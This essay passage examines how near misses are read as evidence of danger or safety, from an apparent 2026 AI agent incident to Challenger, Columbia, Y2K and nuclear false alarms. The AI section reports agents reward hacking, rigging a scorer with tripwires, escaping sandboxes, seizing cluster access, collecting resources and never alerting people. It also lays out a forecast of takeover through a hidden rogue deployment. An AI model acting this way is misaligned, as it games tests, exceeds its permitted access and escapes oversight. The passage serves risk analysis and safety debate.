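Threat models, which describe who or what might cause a particular harm and by which steps, could supply the first two requirements. But they can include only paths that somebody has thought of. The corrosion at Davis-Besse could have led to a familiar kind of accident, but a new kind of AI failure may not.

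A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It would require a developer to name each barrier and explain why it should hold. After an incident, investigators could mark which barriers had failed and see which were left. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra, who works on threat models at METR, says METR would like companies to start by making safety cases voluntarily and having outside experts check them. METR is also developing tests in which its staff try to get bad behaviour past a company's monitors. Those tests could provide actual failure rates, at least for monitors. Cotra expects many of METR's methods to stop working once AI is far more intelligent than people.

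### Cotra's "more than 50%"

Cotra was one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Shortly after they published their findings, she wrote that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", Platformer reports. The 50% was not the probability that a takeover would happen, or that this attack could have become one.

Cotra's figure measures the distance from the reward hacks that people knew about six months earlier to a takeover in which agents first gain control of the AI company itself. She measures it along what she calls "propensity dimensions": the number of agents involved, how well they cooperate, how ambitious and long-lasting their forbidden goals are, and how much they deceive. The figure is therefore mostly about what the agents were inclined to attempt, not whether they could have succeeded. As for their capabilities, she thought that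 within six months agents would probably be able to set up a lasting rogue deployment hidden from the company running them.

Cotra told Dwarkesh Patel that a typical reward hack used to involve one agent spending a few minutes altering the tests its program was supposed to pass. In a more ambitious case that METR described in May, a model accidentally crashed part of the service that supplied its tasks, then spent hours trying to hack into METR to restart it. In July, by contrast, dozens to hundreds of agents worked together for days on each of several projects.

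In one project, the agents set tripwires to find out how the scorer worked. They rigged the file holding their answer to send information to the message board when the scorer opened it. Submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so only the other agents could benefit. One agent that still had a large budget agreed to take part under pressure from the others. It reasoned, "Our own utility may be already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

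In another project, agents rewrote the programs they were supposed to attack to make impossible tasks possible, then tried to get OpenAI's system to load the altered versions. They also worked on getting better internet access before they had a specific use for it, because it might help "the collective". Cotra finds this especially worrying because agents that gather general-purpose resources can use them for almost anything.

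The rest of the path is a forecast. Cotra's scenario has roughly five steps. Agents set up a deployment without anyone at the company knowing, and keep it hidden. They win over newer models, perhaps by corrupting their training data. As the company hands more of its research to AI, the agents gain control of it. Finally, they use that control to gain power over governments and armies that have come to rely on the company's models.

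Two people could accept all five steps and still disagree widely about the danger. If each step has a 50% chance of success once the previous one has happened, the chance of completing all five is about 3%, but if each has a 10% chance, it is one in 100,000. On the NRC's scale, the first figure is about 30 times the threshold for a significant precursor, and the second would still count as a precursor. Both numbers are invented, and no one has the data to choose between them. The steps also depend on one another, since agents that had disabled the monitoring would find the later steps easier.

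Cotra herself points to facts that make the July attack less frightening. The agents barely thought about people, and when they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July, they made so much noise that security staff noticed and soon shut them down. But she suspects they were careless because they expected only an automated scorer to check their transcripts. If they had read that people would check, as people at METR do, she thinks they would probably have put the same effort into fooling them.

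### An impossible test and an open door

Critics of the "rogue AI" description accept most of these events but explain them differently. In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio stresses OpenAI's decisions to turn off the safeguards, set tasks that could not be solved, and leave a way out through the package server. Salvaggio calls the result less "rogue" than "off leash". On this view, the real worry is that people stop taking responsibility for systems they designed and failed to watch.

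Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering "could have perfectly prevented this incident". Khlaaf adds that OpenAI benefits from talk of autonomy and intent, because it makes the company look less responsible and its products more powerful. The mathematician Ann Dooms, quoted by VUB, a university in Brussels, also thinks that describing the agents as if they were people has hidden serious technical blunders. Dooms's proposed remedy is a better reward function, the formula that determines what a model is rewarded for in training.

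Haldar writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack* that the missing engineering included recording the agents' actions somewhere the agents could not write, so that they could not fake the record. OpenAI should also have monitored the network traffic in and out of the sandboxes, which is standard practice for anyone who runs servers.

Khlaaf and Haldar explain why the agents got out, and their account of how to prevent the break-in is hard to fault. The agents could not have reached Hugging Face if the test machines had been cut off from every outside network. But the agents' behavior can be worrying even if the barriers were weak. Cotra is asking what the agents did once they could get out, and what similar agents might do behind the next weak barrier.

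Salvaggio's claim about the safeguards also goes further than OpenAI's early statements. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* points out that OpenAI had at that point admitted only to leaving out the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. Those filters are separate from any training that makes a model less inclined to cheat. In the same collection, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris guesses that some of the models had received no such training. If so, the attack could not show that the training fails. Shlegeris worried that people concerned about misalignment would overclaim and "look foolish when more evidence comes out".

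Salvaggio's best observation may be that "1,200 agents" means "one model, run 1,200 times", which is a useful corrective to talk of AI civilizations. (A small share of the agents were running a second model.) But it makes the danger look worse, for the same reason that the shared battery did. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of alerting a person, the chance that none of them would do so would be about six in a million. Platformer reports that the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered raising the alarm, and that none did so. Either the chance for each agent was far below 1%, or the agents tended to fail together. Anyone hoping that one agent in a large group will report the others should assume that the agents are much less independent than their number suggests.

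The critics have good reason to say that the agents had no aim beyond passing a test, and Cotra agrees that the agents were trying to cheat. But she finds this less reassuring than the critics do, because agents that aim only to pass a test could still use a hidden deployment to help them cheat. The agents' lack of interest in people may have been luck, like the lunch break that saved the workers from Corcoran's steam pipe.

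In *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, ndurner reports a more optimistic reply from a commentator named Bradley, who argues that developers will fix reward hacking because it makes their products worse. Bradley notes that developers have already stopped models from cheating on coding tests in simpler ways. ndurner answers that cheating on evaluations is exactly where a less controllable successor would hide. A developer can fix only the cheating it detects, so Bradley's argument depends on detection improving at least as fast as the models do.

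### Facts that would move each side

The most useful experiment would be to rerun the July test with only solvable tasks. Cotra and her critics agree that the impossible tasks mattered a lot. She told Dwarkesh Patel that the tasks being impossible seems to have mattered more than their being about hacking, and cited a biology task with a missing tool, in which an agent also broke out of its sandbox. If agents with solvable tasks still built message boards and attacked outside companies, Salvaggio's explanation would be much weaker. If they just did their work, the danger would depend more on how often people set impossible tasks by mistake, as OpenAI did in May with a spreadsheet.

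A second rerun could test Cotra's prediction about deceiving people. The experimenters would change the paper the agents found so that it described human reviewers instead of an automated scorer. If the agents then began watching staff and hiding from them, the critics could not easily call the attack a quirk of one test. If the agents gave up or reported the problem, Cotra would have good reason to lower her figure.

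Nobody can run either experiment on the main model while OpenAI keeps it shut down. Cotra calls the model a "tremendously useful scientific artifact" and thinks researchers should be able to study it under tighter security. OpenAI could also settle Shlegeris's question by saying whether it had trained the model to avoid misconduct. Some evidence already counts against blaming everything on a prototype that lacked this training, since agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, also took part.

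The existing transcripts could show how much the agents sacrificed for one another. Many of them believed they were "poisoned", meaning they had seen a forbidden answer and would fail whatever they did. An agent that expects to fail anyway gives up little by volunteering. The agent that started the tripwire project backed out of a riskier experiment of its own, partly because it saw more than a 10% chance of ruining its run. If nearly all the volunteers thought they would fail anyway, Cotra's evidence of selfless cooperation would be weaker. She says the agents' altruism had limits, and that they tended to accept a loss when the benefit to the others was large.

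Agents took over OpenAI's research cluster in the week of 13 to 19 July, but the outside investigators had no mandate to study that week. Patel, quoted by Platformer, writes that the public evidence is consistent with the agents having set up a lasting rogue deployment inside the company, though he doubts that they did. OpenAI's records from that week may show whether any agent tried to start other agents of its own. An attempt would mean that agents had begun the first step of Cotra's path, and it would be hard to dismiss as a side effect of a badly designed test. If the agents had the access to do this and never tried, that would be some of the best evidence yet for the critics.

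## Why people read near misses as proof of safety

A near miss is evidence of both danger and safety. In experiments, people tend to read it as a sign of safety, and NASA staff have done so as readily as students.

### The lucky manager

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a fictional space mission. In a later article for *Harvard Business Review*, they described the story that participants read. Short of time, the manager had skipped a peer review and an investigation into a possible design flaw. Each participant then got one of three endings:

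- The spacecraft worked.
- The flaw caused a problem, but the sun happened to be at an angle that let the spacecraft keep sending data.
- The flaw caused the same problem, the sun was at the wrong angle, and the mission failed.

The manager had made the same decisions in every version. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, but rated significantly lower the manager whose mission failed. An organization that judges its staff this way will promote the lucky manager, who will have no reason to stop skipping reviews.

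In another experiment, participants driving a rover on Mars learned that a severe dust storm was almost certain, and that such a storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. Half also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. About three-quarters of that half chose to keep driving, compared with 13% of the others.

Both groups still put the risk at 40%, though the earlier escapes could have been a sensible reason to doubt that figure. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses had changed how dangerous the storm felt, but not necessarily how likely people thought a failure was. If that is right, repeating the number to someone who has had a lucky escape won't help much.

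A closely related bias, judging a decision by its outcome, has held up in a larger experiment. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) had 692 people evaluate a decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Those who read that the operation had succeeded rated the decision higher by about 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect. Even among people who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was 0.64 standard deviations. *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) reports signs of the same bias in how pilots think about close calls.

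### "Did not happen" and "almost happened"

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. People who saw it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger next time and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of expertise.

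Dillon's *Close encounters* distinguishes "resilient" near misses, which people see as harm avoided, from "vulnerable" ones, which they see as harm that almost happened. If a cyclist clears a car at a junction by half a second, the driver could see it either way. A driver who thinks "nobody got hurt" will probably take the junction at the same speed tomorrow, while one who pictures the cyclist half a second slower may brake. Some visible harm makes the second reading easier, so a near miss that buckles the cyclist's wheel might do more for safety at the junction than one that causes no damage.

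Airlines show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, studied American carriers' records from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after accidents and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger, even though these can have equally dangerous causes.

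Other evidence is mixed. People in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, and it missed them. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that this unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in residents' decisions about Hurricane Fran later that year. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* reviews research on farmers, some of whom became more cautious after a close call, while others concluded that they had the situation under control. The caution may also fade with time. So the experiments are good evidence that a lucky escape *can* make people take more risks, but they are a poor guide to how often it does.

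### O-rings before Challenger

An organization can come to read near misses as proof of safety one decision at a time. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Engineers see equipment behave in a way its designers did not expect, find reasons to accept the behaviour, and then judge the next surprise against that new standard. Vaughan argued that NASA's managers had mostly been following their own rules, not cynically breaking them.

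The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint between two sections of a booster rocket. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup, with putty to shield them from the heat. Neither NASA nor Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings, according to *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the presidential commission on the accident.

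NASA and Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had reason to worry about the booster joints before the shuttle flew. In a 1977 test, a joint opened under pressure when it should have closed. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol disagreed, and the design was not changed.

| Date | What engineers learned | What NASA accepted |
|---|---|---|
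| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | The top-level review for the next flight did not mention it |
| December 1982 | The backup ring might not seal once pressure had built up | NASA waived its rule requiring a backup, a week before a launch |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded rings in two joints | Erosion up to a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches |
| January 1985 | Gas had got past primary rings, and heat had reached a backup | Thiokol called this "not desirable but is acceptable" |
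| June 1985 | A primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas had eroded its backup | Flights continued under a waiver |

The 0.090-inch limit seemed to have a scientific basis because Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas could remove no more than that from a ring, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had still held in a laboratory test. But the calculation assumed that the ring would seal. The ring that engineers examined in June 1985 had not sealed, and it had lost nearly twice the calculated maximum.

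Officials blamed a leak test that was too gentle to reveal the bad seal, and relied on a stronger one for later flights. But the stronger test could blow holes in the putty, giving hot gas a path to the O-rings. After NASA adopted this test for the joints between booster sections, more than half of the flights had damage there.

The badly eroded ring came from a different joint, at the rocket's nozzle. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, placed a "launch constraint" on that problem. The constraint was supposed to hold up flights until engineers fixed the problem or showed that it would not recur, but he then waived it for every flight, including Challenger's last. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, later suggested to him that if the calculation had failed for the nozzle joint, it was also suspect for the others.

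Some engineers drew that conclusion at the time. On 31 July 1985, Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly warned that if the same thing happened between two booster sections, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and failure would mean loss of life. In Thiokol's tests, a ring lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The joints were at about 31°F when Challenger launched. Hot gas or its heat had reached booster seals on 14 of the 24 earlier flights, and all 24 had returned safely.

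Normalization is only part of the explanation, because some people apparently never received the warning that others misread. Senior officials do not seem to have known about the launch constraint, and John Young, the chief astronaut, called the joint "the secret seal".

The physicist Richard Feynman, who also sat on the commission, attacked the reasoning of those who did know. In one review, officials had noted that erosion went only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and called this "a safety factor of three". In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman compared this to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under the load it was built to carry. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack.

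### Foam before Columbia

NASA went through much the same process with insulating foam. Its specifications did not allow debris from the shuttle's fuel tank to hit the orbiter, the part that carried the crew, but debris damaged the orbiter on the first flight in 1981. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which drew on Vaughan's work, reported in 2003 that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures. The orbiters kept landing safely, and NASA came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights.

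In October 2002, a large piece of foam fell from a space shuttle's fuel tank and dented a booster. Managers had classed earlier foam losses from that part of the tank as in-flight anomalies, but they gave this one a less serious label and launched two more shuttles before the analysis was finished. On 16 January 2003, foam from the same part of the tank struck the left wing of the second shuttle, Columbia. The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven people aboard.

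While Columbia was in orbit, managers turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the wing, partly because earlier shuttles had survived foam strikes. But those strikes had mostly hit the tiles on the orbiter's underside. The fatal piece hit a panel on the front edge of the wing, and when investigators fired foam at a similar panel, it punched a hole about 16 inches across. NASA had little evidence from its years of safe landings about what foam would do to the front edge.

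Leaders can make this mistake less likely. Design World describes a study of anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. Staff were more likely to recognize near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when the project seemed important.

### What a barrier that held is evidence of

Feynman noticed that NASA's managers were using the shuttle's record selectively. They put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100. If the managers had been right, almost every flight should have gone perfectly. The frequent trouble with the seals was evidence that the true risk was much higher.

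Invented numbers can illustrate the point. Suppose an engineer doesn't know whether a system is fragile or robust. In a fragile system, a failure tests the last barrier in half of all years, and the barrier then holds 80% of the time. In a robust system, a failure tests the last barrier in only 5% of years, and the barrier then holds 99% of the time. This year a failure tested the last barrier, and the barrier held.

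| What the engineer considers | Probability if fragile | Probability if robust | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The barrier held when tested | 0.80 | 0.99 | Robust, by about 1.2 to 1 |
| Something went wrong *and* the barrier held | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0495 | Fragile, by about 8 to 1 |
| There was no accident this year | 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.90 | 1 − 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.9995 | Robust, by about 1.1 to 1 |

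People are reassured that the barrier held, but the fact that it was needed is much more informative. After the near miss, an engineer who began with no opinion either way should be about 89% confident that the system is fragile.

The gap widens with time. Over ten years with five near misses and no accidents, someone who counts only accidents has evidence favoring robustness by nearly three to one. Someone who also counts the near misses has evidence favoring fragility by about 1,400 to one, if the years are independent.

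People are sometimes right to be reassured by a near miss, though. Two houses on the same street face the same hurricanes, so the arrival of a storm doesn't suggest that either house is badly built. If a roof survives, its owner has a small reason to trust it. The eight-to-one result depends on fragile systems having more close calls than sound ones. That was true of the O-rings, because a sound joint would have kept the gas away from them. It is probably also true of an AI agent that keeps testing the limits of its sandbox, because how often it does this depends partly on how its developer trained it.

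### Would AI warnings reassure people?

Long before 2026, some writers on AI expected early accidents to mislead people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic and a military drone firing on civilians. In his scenario, investigators find that the machines misjudged the situation, so developers build smarter ones, which have fewer accidents. After years of this, people have good evidence that smarter AI is safer. Then a developer builds a system smart enough to realize that it will be released if it behaves well in tests. Its good behaviour is then weak evidence of how it will act after release, much as foam strikes on the space shuttle's tiles were weak evidence of what a strike would do to its wing.

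The accidents Bostrom describes reassure people because they look stupid. The Hugging Face intrusion also looked somewhat stupid, since the agents were mostly trying to game a scorer that OpenAI wasn't using. People who focus on that blunder may see the intrusion as a disaster that did not occur. Ajeya Cotra found the intrusion alarming because of what the agents had been willing to do.

Others doubted that a convincing failure would ever happen. To frighten sceptics, an AI system would have to be capable enough to attempt something terrible but not to succeed. There may be few such systems, and if progress is fast, developers may move past them within months. A system that could plan well might also wait to act until it expected to succeed.

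This argument depends on a system's abilities rising together, and so far they haven't. OpenAI's agents were skilled enough to break into other companies but drew too much attention to keep control of OpenAI's own research cluster. Running agents many times also makes an early failure more likely. If an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of trying something drastic on a given run, the chance of at least one attempt in 1,000 independent runs is about 63%. The July attack shows that agents can alarm many people and still fail, but it doesn't settle whether a failed attempt at something much larger would come before a successful one.

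Even a frightening event may not move people who are waiting for others to react. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, argued in 2017 that there would be no "fire alarm" for human-level AI, meaning no signal that makes it socially acceptable to worry. Yudkowsky cited an experiment in which smoke seeped into a room. Three-quarters of people who were alone reported it, but only one in ten did so when two actors beside them ignored it. In 2022 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a political version of the argument. The covid pandemic had killed millions, Soares noted, and governments still had not stopped research that makes viruses more dangerous. (The US government did order a pause in funding for some of that research in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began.)

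More hopefully, many small events may persuade people where one large event doesn't. Suppose someone thinks the odds that AI agents are seriously dangerous are 1 to 1,000, and each new incident is twice as likely if they are dangerous as if they aren't. No single incident would change that person's mind, but ten would bring the odds to about even.

That calculation works only if the incidents are separate pieces of evidence. Ten agents exploiting the same open connection would be much weaker evidence than ten unrelated incidents. People also have to read each incident as a sign of danger. At NASA, repeated damage to the seals alarmed Boisjoly, but it also gave reviewers more examples of flights that had landed safely. OpenAI's staff likewise saw three signs of trouble before the July attack and carried on.

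Repeated incidents are more likely to persuade people that a system is unsafe if they have fixed their standard in advance. Before a test, a developer could write down that agents should never reach an outside system, then treat any connection as a design failure, even if no harm followed. NASA had such a standard for the O-rings, but went wrong when it let the damage it was finding determine how much damage was acceptable.

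### The quiet New Year of 2000

Preventing a disaster completely may leave even less evidence of danger than a near miss does. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* compares safety precautions to snapping one's fingers to keep elephants away. People who have never had a serious accident conclude that the precautions were unnecessary, just as someone who sees no elephants concludes that the snapping was unnecessary.

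The best-known example is Y2K, also called the millennium bug. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. The fault was already causing failures by 1997, when a grocer in Michigan sued a supplier because the store's cash registers crashed on credit cards that expired in 2000. Governments and companies around the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs, and 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures. Many people now remember the warnings as a false alarm.

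Sceptics of the Y2K repairs can point out that Italy and Russia, among others, spent far less and also avoided disaster. Defenders answer that some of those countries depended less on computers, that they benefited from software other people had already corrected, and that they could fix small faults as they appeared. Some of the repair money was probably wasted. But the quiet New Year can't settle the argument, because both sides would expect it whether the repairs had worked or there had been little to repair.

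The faults that slipped through are better evidence. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated pregnant women's ages after the date changed, giving more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Tests on unrepaired software are better still, because programmers could set the clock forward and watch what broke. An AI developer that trains a dangerous tendency out of a model could do something similar by keeping the old version and running it in a sealed copy of the same environment. Without the old version, the developer could show only an uneventful record to anyone who thought the repair had been unnecessary.

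## Nuclear close calls that were hidden, denied or disputed

NASA's engineers and managers could all examine the damage they argued about, but when a nuclear weapon or missile-warning system fails, the few people who know the details usually can't discuss them. Everyone else has to judge the event years later from the records governments have released, and that judgment may change as more are released.

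### One switch at Goldsboro

In January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, killing three of its crew and dropping two hydrogen bombs. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* reports that one bomb, about 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, opened its parachute and began to arm itself as it fell.

That bomb had four safety devices. According to *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina*, the aircraft's break-up defeated two of them and the fall set off a third. When the bomb hit the ground, it produced a firing signal, and only the fourth device, a low-voltage switch, prevented an explosion.

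The 1961 Goldsboro crash was public knowledge from the start. The physicist Ralph Lapp soon published an account of how close the bomb had come to exploding, but got some details wrong. In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, reviewed a popular account of the accident in a secret memo. According to Restricted Data's *Final Switch Goldsboro 1961* (2013), Jones corrected major errors, such as an overstated yield, but agreed that only "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe.

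*When the Eastern Seaboard Nearly Became a Fallout Zone*, by Kelly, quotes a Guardian article saying that the government repeatedly denied that safety flaws in its weapons had ever put American lives at risk. Connecticut Public (2013) reports that the public could not read Jones's verdict until September 2013, when the writer Eric Schlosser gave the memo to the Guardian. For half a century, anyone who wanted to dismiss the story could point to real mistakes in the published version.

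Jones also judged the bomb too unsafe for airborne alert, the practice of keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. The practice had ended by then. According to Arms Control Wonk (2013), the Pentagon continued it for seven years after Goldsboro and stopped only after B-52s carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968.

### False alarms in Colorado and near Moscow

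On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian warning centre in Colorado, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. The pattern matched an all-out attack rather than a local glitch, according to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015). The apparent cause was a routine test of an overworked computer system, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* from the National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington that obtains and publishes secret government records.

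Newspapers reported the alarm within a day. A memo to President Carter, which the National Security Archive has also published, said the system was designed to pass on such warnings "properly and automatically". The memo attributed the concern to people "unfamiliar with the technical and procedural safeguards".

The false warnings recurred seven months later, in June 1980. NORAD constantly tested its communication lines by sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing computer chip changed some of the zeros to twos, so the routine test itself caused a false alarm. After a second such warning three days later, some bomber crews started their engines, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Defense Secretary Harold Brown now told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious",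 according to records published by the National Security Archive.

Even the best-known story about these alarms may be wrong. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) quotes the memoirs of Robert Gates, a later CIA director, in which the 1979 alarm woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning. But that alarm sounded mid-morning in Washington. The alarm of 3 June 1980 did come at night, and William Odom, the aide who supposedly telephoned Brzezinski, noted that he had monitored the conference call and found it "eerie". Brzezinski may have merged the two events.

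On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The system could give at most 25 minutes' warning. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, decided that the alarm was false. He later told interviewers that the system had shown only five missiles, and that a real attack would have begun with far more. Sunlight reflecting off clouds probably caused the false alarm.

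The Soviet government kept silent about the alarm, as it had about the anthrax at Sverdlovsk. Petrov's former commander, Yuri Votintsev, described it in a Russian military history journal in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Petrov said that his superiors had reprimanded him for leaving his log incomplete.

Many people now credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles finds it more telling that the General Staff in Moscow accepted Petrov's conclusion at once. Miles argues that officers living in fear of an American attack would have challenged it. On this reading, Petrov was one of several barriers to nuclear war, and the General Staff was another sound one.

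### The general who advised waiting

Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, its annual rehearsal of the procedures for using nuclear weapons, in which headquarters staff exchanged messages about an imaginary war. Relations with the Soviet Union were already bad. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard, and the United States was about to station new missiles in Europe.

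The fullest American review is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. It lists features that were new in 1983, including a different procedure for releasing weapons and messages that moved forces, on paper, from normal readiness to general alert. It also describes an unprecedented Soviet reaction, in which air units stopped ordinary flights from 4 to 10 November, helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them, and some forces went on 30-minute readiness.

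Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, learned part of this on 5 November. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, reported that Soviet fighter-bombers in East Germany had gone on alert. One squadron had asked to leave the jamming equipment off its aircraft because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. Perroots's analysts suspected that the squadron was loading weapons it had never carried before.

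Perroots's commander asked whether American forces should raise their readiness too, and Perroots advised waiting. In December he read a second report, about Soviet units in Poland, which described "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". In a 1989 memo that the State Department later published, Perroots wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known this in November.

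The halt in Soviet flying should have been a warning, but each day without flights had an innocent explanation. The halt began on a Wednesday night and continued through Thursday and Friday. Then came the weekend, and Monday was the anniversary of the Russian Revolution. The Americans raised a warning only after a week, when photographs showed fully armed fighters.

### Three American readings

In May and August 1984, American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not see "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". They attributed the talk of war mainly to propaganda, which was a reasonable suspicion because Moscow wanted to frighten Western Europeans into refusing the new missiles. The State Department then asked for a version to give to NATO allies. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) found that this version left out the Able Archer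 exercise and the Soviet response, so the countries that had taken part did not learn from it how Soviet forces had reacted.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, gave a more alarming account. The KGB had a project, RYaN, to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack, and Gordievsky said fear at KGB headquarters peaked during the exercise. He defected in 1985, and his story first became public in a 1988 book.

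Perroots reopened the question in January 1989 with a memo he sent as he retired. In response, the Board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews. It concluded that the 1984 assessments had understated the danger, and that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". These conclusions became public only in October 2015.

The Board objected less to the agencies' conclusion than to their certainty. It wanted analysts to estimate both how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose that ignoring a real scare would be 1,000 times as costly as taking precautions against a fake one. If *p* is the probability that the scare is real, precautions are worthwhile when

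*p* × 1,000 > (1 − *p*) × 1

which is true for any *p* above about 0.1%. An analyst could be 95% sure that the Soviet Union was bluffing and still advise changing the next exercise.

### What the documents on each side can show

Jones and colleagues, whose organization had fought for the report's release for over a decade, announced that it showed the war scare was real. The Board had "little doubt" that the Soviet side was worried, but added that the depth of the concern was "difficult to gauge". Jones and colleagues quoted the passage with an ellipsis in place of that qualification.

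Miles examined records from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact and found little sign of a scare. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the "central and fundamental decisions" about RYaN had still not been made. RYaN's list of 292 warning signs was not final until 1986. East German officers knew much of NATO's script in advance, and the Czechoslovak report covered the exercise in barely more than a page. The Politburo, the main Soviet decision-making body, had held an emergency meeting about the Korean airliner, but at its first meeting after Able Archer it discussed only domestic matters.

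| Evidence | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| American intercepts and photographs | Some Soviet units prepared to use nuclear weapons | They show what units did, not what leaders believed |
| Gordievsky's testimony | KGB headquarters feared a surprise attack | He did not know about the military alert, and nobody has found the key telegram he described |
| East German and Czechoslovak reports | Warsaw Pact analysts recognized an exercise | Most of the Soviet military and KGB files remain closed |
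| Politburo records | Leaders did not treat the exercise as a crisis | The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was ill and working from his sickbed |
| Later interviews with Soviet officials | They did not expect an imminent attack | People may forget fear or prefer not to admit it |
| A Soviet General Staff article from February 1984 | Officers found NATO's exercises hard to tell from real preparations | It came out three months later and covers the whole year |

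The date the alert ended is also disputed. Miles puts it at 9 November, the day the imaginary war turned nuclear. If that is right, Soviet commanders relaxed just when a disguised attack would have been most likely. The Board says only that the alert had apparently ended by 11 November.

Miles has strong, though not complete, evidence against the claim that Soviet leaders mistook the exercise for an attack and nearly ordered a strike. A separate claim is that events could have escalated if the Americans had answered the Soviet alert with one of their own. Even if Soviet leaders were not afraid on 5 November, they might have become afraid on 6 November if American bombers had begun loading real weapons. Perroots asked what would have happened then, which can't be inferred from the minutes of a calm Politburo meeting.

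The State Department's historians concluded that the reasons for the Soviet alert remain unclear, but that judgment no longer appears in the volume where it was first published. The Daily Beast's *State Department Deletes Records About Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* reports that the volume went online in 2021, disappeared in 2022 and returned in January 2025 without its 15 pages on Able Archer. The National Security Archive (2025), which has republished the missing pages, quotes an official as saying the department "was not required to provide public notice".

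### "The system worked"

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested two theories of safety against the nuclear record. According to high reliability theory, organizations can run dangerous technology safely if their leaders put safety first, build in backups and learn from mistakes. According to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", failures in complex systems combine in ways that nobody foresees, and extra safeguards can add to the complexity. Sagan found more support for Perrow's theory.

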